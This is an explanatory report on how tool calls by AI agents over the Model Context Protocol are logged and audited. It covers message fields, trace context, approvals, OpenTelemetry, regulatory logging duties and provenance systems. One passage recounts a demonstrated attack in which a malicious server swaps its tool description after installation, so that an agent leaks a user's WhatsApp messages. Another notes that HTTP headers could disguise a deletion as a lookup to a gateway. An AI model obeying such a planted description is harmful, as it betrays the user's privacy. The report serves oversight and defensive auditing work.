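# Auditing AI agents through the Model Context Protocol: what tool-call logs record and what they leave out

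## How an AI agent calls a simulator or a database through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software such as databases, simulators and laboratory instruments. The AI company Anthropic published it in November 2024, and Anthropic's main competitors have since adopted it. When a model uses MCP, it writes a request, another program carries the request out, and the result returns to the model as text. Because every request passes from the model to another program, someone can record it at that point.

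That boundary matters to anyone who has to reconstruct what an AI system did, such as an engineer tracing a cracked part or an investigator looking into a deleted database. They usually also want to know on what basis the system decided to act. MCP makes the actions easy to record, but the basis for them is much harder to recover, partly because of how the protocol divides up the work.

### Models, agents and tools

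A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Training shapes how the model responds, but its information about the particular job comes from the context. On its own, a language model can explain how to run a simulation but can't run one.

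A tool is a function outside the model, such as "run this simulation" or "query this table", that the model can request. The model makes the request by writing the tool's name and arguments as text in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format and acts on it. A tool call is one such request together with its result. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it can request an action, receive the result and continue, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

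Many agents also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Seismology modeling agent* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ReAct, a 2022 design, as the template for many later systems. In ReAct, the model writes a passage of reasoning, requests an action, and then uses the result to write its next passage. Experiments are needed to determine whether the chain of thought really contains an agent's reasons, though it seems the obvious place to look for them.

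### Hosts, clients, servers and backends

*Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes the three kinds of program that share the work in MCP. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It holds the conversation, enforces permissions and controls which connections are allowed. The host contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is the program that offers tools and executes them, and it can run on a remote machine or on the user's own laptop.

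The backend is the simulator, instrument or database that the server operates on the agent's behalf. In the seismology case, it is SPECFEM, a suite of programs that simulate how seismic waves travel through the Earth. A researcher who uses SPECFEM by hand edits several text files holding dozens to hundreds of parameters, then runs separate programs to build the mesh, prepare the databases and step the waves through time. Ren and colleagues wrote MCP servers that offer these stages to an agent as tools. The agent requests a mesh or a solver run, and the server handles the files and the command line.

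### One job, message by message

In a hypothetical job, a steel bracket comes out of heat treatment at 600 °C. Cooling it too fast makes the surface shrink before the core, which leaves residual stress in the metal, but cooling it slowly keeps the furnace occupied for longer. An engineer types a request into the host to choose a cooling rate for bracket 17 that keeps the residual stress below 120 megapascals and to save the choice in the results database. The host has two clients, one for a simulation server and one for a database server.

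The model needs a description of each tool before it can use it, so each client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The simulation server replies with one tool, `run_thermal_sim`, a short description of it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. Suppose the description includes the remark "typical cooling rate: 5 °C per minute". The database server replies with a tool named `save_result`. The host merges the two lists and places them in the model's context. These names, descriptions and schemas are the tool metadata, and they are normally the only information the model has about a tool it has not yet used.

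The model now writes its first request, a simulation at 10 °C per minute. As the Model Context Protocol's walkthrough for developers describes it, the host application intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation. The host may first ask the engineer to approve the call (the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse one). The solver runs and the reply comes back: 148 megapascals, over the limit. The host adds that figure to the context and runs the model again, and the model asks for a second simulation at 5 °C per minute. On the wire, the request looks like this:

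```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_thermal_sim",
    "arguments": {
      "part_id": "bracket-17",
      "start_temp_c": 600,
      "end_temp_c": 50,
      "cooling_rate_c_per_min": 5
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "plant-assistant",
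        "version": "1.4"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

And the server's reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"run_id\": \"sim-0412\", \"peak_stress_mpa\": 96, \"cooling_time_min\": 110}"
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
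      "run_id": "sim-0412",
      "peak_stress_mpa": 96,
      "cooling_time_min": 110
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The messages are in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the labels. The main content of the request is in `name`, which identifies the tool, and `arguments`, which holds the inputs. The reply gives the same figures twice, once as text and once as structured data that a program can check against a schema. If the agent had asked for an impossible rate, `isError` would be `true` and the text would explain the mistake, so that the model could correct the argument and try again. A failed call produces a request and a reply, just as a successful one does.

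The `id` pairs a reply with its request, but it is not a permanent reference, because the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows a sender to reuse an id once the earlier request is no longer waiting for an answer. The client's name and version are optional, and the client supplies them itself without any verification by the protocol.

At 96 megapascals, the part is within the limit. The model writes a third request, for `save_result`, with the part number, the rate of 5 and the run identifier `sim-0412` as arguments. The database server inserts a row and returns its number, and the model tells the engineer which rate it chose. Clients and servers have now exchanged ten messages, including those for the two listings. The model copied `sim-0412` from one call into the next because the protocol, since its 2026 revision, keeps no session that would link the calls. An auditor can use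 the copied identifier to trace the database row back to the simulation behind it.

### Why the reason stays behind

Neither the model nor the server has a full view of the exchange. The model sees the tool's metadata and results but not its implementation. If the simulation server switched to a coarser mesh or returned a stored answer from the day before, its reply might look exactly the same. When the server runs SPECFEM, a single call may edit files and run several programs without the model mentioning any of them.

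The protocol also deliberately limits what a server can see. One design principle in its architecture chapter is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers: "Full conversation history stays with the host." The operator of a weather service, for example, should not be able to read the medical question that led an agent to ask about pollen. But this also means that a server receiving a `run_thermal_sim` call with a cooling rate of 5 isn't told why the agent chose 5. A tool's author could add a `reason` parameter to the schema for the model to fill in, but the auditor would then have to decide whether to believe the model's explanation.

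In exchange, the auditor gets a uniform message format, so a recorder that can parse one `tools/call` message can parse them all, whether the backend is a furnace model or a payroll table. The recorder can sit in the host, in the server, or in a gateway between them, and its position affects what it captures. The simulation server's log would show two runs and nothing about a database, while the database server's log would show a row citing a run but no record of the run itself. Only the host can keep the engineer's instruction, the model's written reasoning and all three calls together.

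A log of MCP messages can also be less complete than the example suggests. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) describes a draft extension that sends a file directly between the client and a storage service, while only the file's details pass through the MCP server. If the bracket's geometry were sent that way, the log would contain a description of the file but not the file itself.

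Logs have a different gap when software makes the calls from a stored plan. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (Parmar, 2026) describes an engine that acts as a server towards the agent and as a client towards other servers. The agent works out a procedure once and saves it. After that, one `run_workflow` call runs the whole procedure without a model. Parmar tested the engine on the inventory of a computing cluster, where the stored procedure had 67 steps and built a database graph of more than 1,200 entries in under 45 seconds. A recorder in the host would log one call. A recorder placed beyond the engine would log every call, but no model chose those calls at the time. If anyone kept the reasoning behind them, it would be in the record of the earlier session in which the agent designed the procedure.

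Some tools are so general that an auditor can learn almost nothing from their names. When an agent calls a tool that runs arbitrary code, for example, the log entry contains a script, and someone has to work out what the script did.

### From private connectors to a common standard

A uniform recording point is useful only if most agents use it. Developers were connecting models to tools well before MCP. In 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets a model emit a structured request instead of prose. But as Ren and colleagues recount, each AI application had its own function-calling interface or plugin system, so a connector written for one vendor's product did not work with another's. The records of tool calls also varied between applications.

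Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), dated 25 November 2024, offered a single protocol to replace these separate connectors. Anthropic credited the design to David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers and released ready-made servers for several common systems, including Google Drive and the database Postgres. On 9 December 2025, the company gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers by then and named ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) post on the transfer, the existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions. They therefore still decide what MCP messages, and logs of those messages,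 can contain.

The same post reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. By 28 July 2026, the main kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people had contributed to the project by its second anniversary.

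Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives a closer measure by counting calls, and reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level.

What the tools do has also changed. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the model. Tools that change things, by editing files, sending emails or moving money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein notes that the data do not show whether anyone calls a tool after downloading it. Even so, a shift that large makes tool-call logs more important, because a record of edits and payments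 may be the first thing anyone asks for when something is missing, whereas a record of lookups mostly shows what information was available to the agent.

### Five questions for an audit

People use "log" loosely for several different records. A tool-call log is a stored list of tool calls with their arguments, results and times; for the bracket it has three entries. A transcript is the full record of the run, with the instructions, the model's outputs, its written reasoning if the host kept it, and the tool calls and results. An audit trail is a record from which a third party can establish who did what, when, with what effect and under whose authority. Tool-call logs and transcripts do not automatically meet this standard, which is demanding because the third party was not present and has no particular reason to trust the operator.

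Five questions break the standard down and add the matter of reasons. The bracket job gives each of them a concrete form.

1. Who asked? The request names its client as `plant-assistant` 1.4, on the client's own word. The engineer's name appears nowhere in it. Login credentials may tie the connection to an account, but if the engineer clicked "approve" in the host, the request carries no trace of the click.

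2. What did the agent request? Here a tool-call log is at its strongest. It holds the tool's name and every argument exactly as the client sent them.

3. What ran? The reply gives a run identifier and two figures. It has nothing on the solver's version, the mesh or the material data, unless the server's author chose to include them. For those the auditor needs records from the backend.

4. What changed? The database server reported a new row, and only the database can confirm that the row exists and still holds the same values. The opposite case is nastier. If the client stops waiting before the reply arrives, the log shows a request with no result, though the row may well be there.

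5. On what basis did the agent decide? The decision basis consists of those features of the context and the model which, had they been different, would have changed the action. After the failed run at 10 °C per minute the agent went straight to 5. A rate of 7 might have met the stress limit and freed the furnace half an hour sooner. Perhaps the agent wanted a wide safety margin, or perhaps it took 5 from the word "typical" in the tool's description. One could delete that remark and run the model again from the same point, which is roughly how controlled experiments on tool choice work. The log can't settle it, because its three entries would be the same under either explanation.

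## What the protocol specification and the law require to be recorded

If bracket 17 cracks two years from now, an investigator can count only on records that someone had a duty to keep. The MCP specification requires very little record-keeping. It uses MUST for an absolute requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY for an option. Logging tool calls is a SHOULD, listed with the security advice for clients in the specification's chapter on tools: "Log tool usage for audit purposes." The advice doesn't cover what the log should contain or how long it should be kept. Servers must check inputs and limit the rate of calls, but they aren't required to keep logs.

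The specification fixes the content of the messages, so anyone who records the requests will have every field that a request must carry.

### Who asked, and when

The fields in the revision of 28 July 2026 match the five audit questions unevenly:

| Field | Status | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version, client capabilities | Required on every request | What ran? (only which rules the client was following) |
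| Client name and version | Recommended on every request | Who asked? |
| Server name and version | Recommended on every result | What ran? |
| Request ID | Required | What did the agent request? (pairs it with its reply) |
| Operation headers | Required over HTTP | What did the agent request? |
| Trace context | Optional | What ran? (joins records from several systems) |
| Answers to a server's questions | Present when the server has asked and the client has answered | Who asked? (whether someone approved) |

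No field bears on the basis of the decision, and for what changed the auditor has only the server's reply.

A server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version, but it can accept one that doesn't name the client. The Model Context Protocol overview says client and server names are meant for display, logging and debugging, and warns developers not to base security decisions on them.

The specification also reserves no field for the time of a request. The recorded time therefore comes from the recorder's clock, and two recorders with different clocks can put the same calls in different orders. The specification reserves no field for the model either. `plant-assistant` 1.4 is an application, and its vendor could replace the model inside it without changing the version number. The only core message that carries a model's name is the reply to a sampling request, which a server sends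 to use the client's model. The maintainers have deprecated sampling.

Login records give better evidence of who made a request. MCP has an authorization framework for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's own machine normally communicates over standard input and output (stdio) and takes its credentials from its environment. In both cases the credentials identify an account, so if twelve engineers share one service account, the log doesn't show which of them made the request.

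### What the agent requested

Over HTTP, each request now repeats part of its content in headers, the short labelled lines that come before the body of a message. The request for the second simulation might include these three:

```http

Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: run_thermal_sim
Mcp-Param-Part: bracket-17
```

A gateway can read these headers without opening the body. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the headers, monitoring tools previously had limited visibility into MCP traffic. Because the headers repeat information from the body, the two copies may differ, and a gateway could record a harmless lookup while the server carried out a deletion. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject the request if they disagree.

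For an auditor this is one of the stronger guarantees in the protocol, because a gateway's log of tool names should match what the server accepted. But it doesn't cover local servers on stdio, which have no headers, or older versions of the protocol, which don't require the comparison. A gateway that applies rules based on headers should therefore reject requests that use those older versions. The last line in the example appears only if the simulation server's developer marked the part number for copying. The developer couldn't have marked the cooling rate if its type was `number`, because the rules allow only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. If the gateway logs only headers, the log would then show that the agent simulated bracket 17 but not at what rate.

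### Joining records from several systems

The simulation server's log and the database server's log each record part of the bracket job. Trace context, a set of identifiers that travel with a request, can link the two logs. The 2026 revision fixes the identifiers' names as `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The Model Context Protocol proposal describes this as documenting existing practice, since the C# development kit and other software already worked this way.

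The important field is `traceparent`, a string with four parts: a format version, a 32-digit identifier for the whole job, a 16-digit identifier for the step that sent the request, and a flag for whether the sender may have been recording. Suppose the host creates a job identifier when the engineer presses enter and includes it in all three calls. If both servers log it and the simulation server passes it to the solver, an auditor can search for that identifier and find both simulations, the solver's records and the database row. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement describes the result as a single tree that starts in the host and continues into whatever the server calls.

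All of this is optional. When `traceparent` is present it must have the right format, but the protocol doesn't check that its value is accurate, and a badly written client could give two jobs the same identifier. Operators also often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is reasonable for finding slow software, but an investigation may need a trace that wasn't kept.

### Confirmations that travel with the call

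Section 1's engineer could click "approve" in the host without leaving any trace in the request. The 2026 revision has another route, in which the server asks for the approval. It works through what the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) defines as a retry:

1. The client sends a `tools/call` request, for instance to delete three files.
2. The server doesn't act. It replies with the result type `input_required` and a question, such as "Delete 3 files?"
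3. The client gets an answer from the user.
4. The client sends the original request again under a new ID, with the answer attached in a field named `inputResponses`.
5. The server carries out the deletion and replies.

This is better for an audit because the server now receives the approval in a message it can store. In the Model Context Protocol release post, Supabase, a database company, welcomed the change because its tools could now ask the user to confirm before running a query that would delete data.

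An answer of "accept" shows only that the client sent "accept". The protocol can't verify that a person read the question, and a host could be set to approve everything. The procedure also produces two `tools/call` requests for one deletion, so someone who counts requests will count two deletions. If the second request never arrives, an auditor can't tell from the server's log whether the user walked away or the client crashed.

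To match the two requests, a server may include a string called `requestState` in its question, which the client must return unchanged. Only the server needs to be able to read the string, and it may be encrypted, so an outside auditor might need the server operator's help. The specification recommends that the string contain the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. These measures stop an approval from being used for another user or another action, but not from being used twice for the same action before it expires. A server that needs each approval to count only once must enforce that itself.

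### Calls without a session

Until July 2026, a client connecting to a server over HTTP began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to include. An auditor could sort the server's log by session and read each session's calls in order. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the new revision removes both the handshake and the session. The maintainers wanted any copy of a server to answer any request, which makes large services much easier to run.

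Grouping calls by network connection would be a mistake, because clients may mix requests from unrelated conversations on one connection. Apart from trace context, the only way to link calls is by a handle, an identifier that a server gives the model when it needs to remember something between calls. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument. In the shopping basket example from the chapter on tools, `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and each later `add_item` call includes that string.

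Handles are useful to an auditor because they appear in the arguments, which even a simple log will record. They can also link calls to different servers, as `sim-0412` did in the bracket job, while a session covers only one server. But a handle connects only the calls that use it. The failed simulation at 10 °C per minute had its own run identifier, which the model never passed to anything else. The auditor has to infer that this run and the successful one belong to the same job from their shared part number and close timing in the simulation server's log. That inference could be wrong, because two engineers were working on bracket 17 that afternoon.

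Removing sessions from the protocol probably hurt audits less than it seems. Session identifiers were optional, a session didn't have to correspond to one conversation, and the protocol never tied a session to a person. The host still knows which calls belong to which conversation. The loss mainly affects server operators, who can't see inside the host and now depend on clients to send trace context.

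The end of sessions in the Model Context Protocol also made the request ID less useful for identifying a request. A 2025 revision barred a client from using the same ID twice within a session. Without that rule, a year's log may contain thousands of requests with the ID 3, and whoever stores them has to add a unique number to each.

### Lost requests and doubled actions

Suppose the database server inserts the row for bracket 17, but the network fails before its reply reaches the client. Older versions of the protocol let a client reconnect and collect the missing messages. The 2026 revision drops that mechanism, so a broken connection loses the request and the client has to send it again as a new request with a new ID. Because the database server treats every request independently, it may insert a second row.

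The log then has two `save_result` requests with identical arguments and different IDs. The model may have written the request once and the client repeated it automatically, or the model may have written it twice because it failed to account for the first request. These faults need different fixes, but the server-side entries look the same in both cases. A transcript from the host would usually show which one occurred, since it includes each request the model wrote.

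Cancelling a call creates a similar problem. Over HTTP, a client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it expects the reply. The server should then stop work "as soon as practical", which may be after it has added the row to the table, and it must not send anything further about that request. The auditor therefore gets no final message from the server about a cancelled call or a lost one.

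Payment systems handle repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique value that the client sends with each intended action so that the receiver can recognise and ignore repeats. MCP has no such field. A server's author can add one as a tool parameter, and it would be unwise to omit it from tools that move money or delete data.

### Descriptions that change

A tool call contains the tool's name but not the description that the model read before choosing it. That description may have influenced the choice, so an auditor needs the text as it stood at the time. The specification does not give tools a version number. A server may change its list of tools and offer different tools to users with different permissions. It should notify clients of changes, but only those that have subscribed.

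Clients can also cache the tool list for as long as the server's reply allows. The specification's example allows five minutes, during which the model could call a tool based on a description the server has already replaced. Asking the server for its current list afterwards won't reveal this, so the recorder has to store each `tools/list` reply and note which one the model had in its context.

Attackers can exploit this gap. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which a malicious server made an agent expose a user's WhatsApp messages. The server presented a benign tool description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. A log of calls alone would show the agent sending private messages to a stranger, but not the description that made it do so.

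### The Logging feature was for diagnostics

MCP has had a feature named Logging since its early versions, but it can't serve as an audit trail. It carries diagnostic messages from a server to a client, such as "connection failed", with a severity from "debug" up to "emergency". Under the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server must not send these messages unless the client asked for them in that particular request, so the client can switch the record off. The client may also discard any messages it receives. The messages must not contain personal identifying information, which rules out the engineer's name.

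The maintainers deprecated the protocol's logging feature in July 2026. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argued that established tools do the job better and that each extra feature burdens everyone who writes a client or server. The register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows logging to be removed in the first revision published on or after 28 July 2027. The suggested substitutes are OpenTelemetry and, for servers on stdio, stderr, the stream on which a program prints its error messages. The stderr output stays with whoever runs the server, and the protocol does not require them to save it.

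### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values. Spans that share a trace identifier form a tree. OpenTelemetry therefore provides timestamps and a way of grouping calls, both of which the MCP messages lack.

A set of conventions defines the labels for MCP. By default, the span for a tool call records the method, the tool's name, the timing and any error. The arguments and the result are opt-in because they may contain sensitive data. For the bracket job, a default trace would show two calls to `run_thermal_sim` and one to `save_result`, with the duration of each, but not the rates of 10 and 5, the stress of 148 megapascals or the part number. An operator could use this trace to find out why the job took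 so long, but an auditor could see what the agent had asked for only if someone had switched on the optional fields beforehand.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the labels at the "Development" stage, so they can still change, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository for generative AI. They are easier to adopt than their unfinished status suggests. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the official Python kit says that the kit traces every message "out of the box", though an operator still has to set up somewhere to collect and keep the spans.

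OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, warns that a tool that fails during execution returns its error inside an ordinary successful response. A monitor that checks only for protocol errors would therefore count a failed simulation, for example, as a success.

OpenTelemetry can also record an agent's reasoning, but only as plain text. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from the vendor Greptime, observes that multi-step reasoning doesn't fit a fixed schema. OpenTelemetry's wider conventions for generative AI have optional fields for a model's input and output messages, which a host could use to store the engineer's instruction and the chain of thought. This would preserve what the model wrote, but it wouldn't show whether that text explains the call.

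### Should the protocol require more?

The NSA's guide criticizes the specification for leaving audit requirements to implementers, so many products log nothing or keep only minimal operational data. The agency wants a record of every tool and model invocation, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of the results. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and most tamper-evident records are based on it.) It also wants messages to carry signatures and expiry times. The guide was published in May 2026, so it also criticizes the session mechanism that the July revision removed, but its main criticism still applies because the specification still only recommends logging (a SHOULD).

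Duraphe made a related complaint in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* in September 2026, after the new revision. Duraphe, a software engineer writing for an association of privacy professionals, says the release does improve access control, because a company can now decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems. But Duraphe writes that most companies also assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until they have to investigate an incident. Central access control can show that `plant-assistant` had permission to write to the results database, but not that a particular engineer wanted a particular row written.

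Record-keeping rules arguably don't belong in a standard for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves the work to implementers. A protocol can govern what two programs send each other, but it can't make either of them keep a file for six months. HTTP doesn't require websites to keep access logs, but most do. A hospital and a weather service need different records, and requiring everyone to store every tool-call argument would create large collections of private data. Cloud providers, which run many MCP servers, already have their own audit logs.

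This reply holds for storage but is much weaker for the messages themselves. Only the protocol can give every request a standard field for the time, the conversation, the model or the intended action. If each vendor invents its own fields, an auditor must read a different format for every product, which is the problem MCP was supposed to solve. The maintainers accepted this reasoning when they fixed the field names for trace context and made the tool-name headers compulsory. A required idempotency key would be a small addition by comparison. None of the critics' proposals includes a field for the reason behind a call. The NSA's list, for example, covers actions, parameters, identities and results.

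### The EU AI Act

The law can oblige someone to keep a record, which a protocol can't. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does so for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. An agent that picks cooling rates for a steel bracket probably belongs to neither group, so its operator would have no duty under these rules to log anything.

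Three provisions deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, to keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
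- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 lists specific events only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. For these systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Much like the NSA's list, this one covers actions and the people responsible, but it omits why the system judged two faces to be the same.

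Both retention duties apply only to logs under the company's control, and in an MCP deployment the host, the servers and the backends may belong to different firms. A bank that uses an agent to assess loans would have to keep its host's logs, but it may have no access to the records of an outside credit-data server, and the server's operator isn't necessarily a provider or deployer under the Act. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and services, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. But the article exempts suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, as many MCP server developers do.

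Six months is also short for some investigations. Article 18 requires the system's technical documentation to be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator who starts two years after an incident could learn how the system worked in general but find no record of what it did during the incident.

None of the three logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

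The Act's logging articles do not, at least on their face, require a record of the reason for an action. One could argue that the model's written reasoning is an event "relevant" to spotting risks, and a cautious provider might keep it on that ground, but the text doesn't mention it. The closest the Act comes to a duty to give reasons is Article 86, which entitles a person significantly affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the sensitive uses, and the duty falls on the deployer, which in the loan example is the bank. The bank could meet it with an account written weeks later by an employee who might have only the inputs, the tool calls and the outcome to work from. The article doesn't require the deployer to test whether changing the features cited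 in the explanation would have changed the agent's action.

### Standards still in preparation

Article 12 is so general that much depends on the technical standards that supply the details. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. In 2025 it became a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. A draft creates no legal duty, and even the finished standard would be voluntary.

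The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for companies, announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of agents, which treats MCP as one of the relevant standards. The paper invited comments on how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization, and on how agents could log their actions and intent in a verifiable way. The question about logging intent addresses the basis for an agent's decisions more directly than anything in the MCP specification or the logging articles of the AI Act, but the paper doesn't specify what would count as evidence of intent.

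## Working systems that record agents' calls to simulators, instruments and databases

Some laboratories and cloud providers already record far more about agents' tool calls than the MCP specification requires. But most published accounts are demonstrations in which the developers ran an example and showed what their system had stored. None of the accounts reports how often the record was complete, or whether investigators who relied on it reached the right answer.

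### A provenance graph for a metal printer

Provenance is a record of which data, processes and agents a result came from. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) describe PROV-AGENT, a provenance system for AI agents that they developed at two US national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne. It records a model's prompts and responses in the same graph as the simulations and data around them. Some agent software already stored prompts and responses, but separately from the simulations and data, so a researcher couldn't easily trace a bad answer into later results.

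The graph extends W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. PROV has three core classes. An Entity is a piece of data, an Activity is a process, and an Agent is the person or software responsible for a process. PROV-AGENT adds more specific kinds of each:

| PROV class | What PROV-AGENT adds | Example from the printer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Scientific data, prompts, responses, and data on where a task ran and how much computing it used | Sensor readings for layer 2 |
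| Activity | Workflow tasks, tool executions, model invocations | A run of the physics model |
| Agent | AI agents | The agent that picks a setting |

Named links connect the items. A tool execution "used" its inputs, an output "wasGeneratedBy" the execution, and the execution "wasInformedBy" a call to a language model. An auditor can follow the links backwards from a result to the data behind it, or forwards from a faulty reading to everything that depended on it.

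Flowcept, an open-source program from Oak Ridge, does the recording. The programmer marks each MCP tool with a decorator, which is a line above a Python function that adds behaviour without changing the code inside. On the bracket's simulation tool it would look like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
@flowcept_agent_tool
def run_thermal_sim(part_id, cooling_rate_c_per_min):
    ...
```

Each time the function runs, the decorator stores the function's arguments and return value, along with any data on where it ran. If the function calls a language model, a wrapper around the model stores the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. A mesh file that the function opens itself is neither an argument nor a return value, so the programmer would have to record it separately.

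Souza and colleagues designed the graph for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. The printer builds a part layer by layer, and each layer goes through the same steps:

1. Sensors on the printer measure the state of the part.
2. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the consequences of different control choices for the coming layers.
3. An analysis routine scores each choice.
4. An MCP tool sends the scores to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with earlier decisions and guidance from the user. GPT-4o picks one choice.
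5. That choice becomes part of the input for the next layer.

Workflows of this kind can run to thousands of layers, so a mistake at layer 2 could affect everything above it. If the choice for layer 2 looks odd, a researcher can follow the links from that decision to the tool execution that produced it. From there, one path leads to GPT-4o's prompt and response, and another through the scores and the physics model to the original sensor readings.

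Souza and colleagues give five example queries, which look up the full ancestry of a decision, the options and reasoning for one layer, the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, the later activities that a decision influenced, and the origin and spread of erroneous data. The graph can return the exact prompt and response. But the "reasoning" is whatever GPT-4o wrote in its response, and "influenced" means only that a later step had the decision among its inputs. GPT-4o might have picked the same setting for layer 3 without that input.

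The graph contains the prompt because the printer's tool calls GPT-4o itself. In the bracket job, the model runs in the host, and the tool's code never receives the prompt. If Oak Ridge added a second model in a host to decide when to call the printer's tool, the decorator couldn't record that model's instructions and reasoning because they would stay in the host.

The live data connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development at publication, and the example queries ran on a workflow that imitated the printer's. Flowcept stored only an ID and a name for the agent, although the design has room for model and tool versions. If someone rewrote a tool between two prints, the agent entries for both would therefore match. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and they didn't measure how many events Flowcept missed or how much it slowed the work.

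### A microscope server with physical limits

Recording matters more when a tool moves a physical object, since nobody can undo the movement. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) presents NUANCE-MCP, a server with 30 tools for operating an electron microscope. Each tool's schema includes physical limits, such as a stage tilt between −80° and +80° or an exposure between 0.001 and 60 seconds. The server checks every request against these limits before sending anything to the instrument.

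As a test, dos Reis and Dravid told an agent to tilt the stage to 95°. The agent requested that angle, and the server rejected the request with an error naming the argument and the limit. The agent then reported the rejection and proposed an angle within range. The microscope's own log would not show any of this, because no command reached the microscope. Only logging in the server or the host can record the attempt, and a laboratory would want to know about an agent that repeatedly asks for impossible angles.

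The limits catch only impossible values. An exposure of 50 seconds passes the check but may still ruin a delicate specimen. Dos Reis and Dravid call their method "bounded execution" rather than safety, and they leave specimen damage to other safeguards.

Their server has two more features that help an auditor. Long analyses run as jobs, with separate tool calls to start a job, check its progress, collect its result or stop it, so the log shows how the analysis developed. By convention, an agent uses its first call to check which backend is connected. The response is worth keeping because the same 30 tools can operate a real or a simulated microscope, and the later calls would look the same in both cases.

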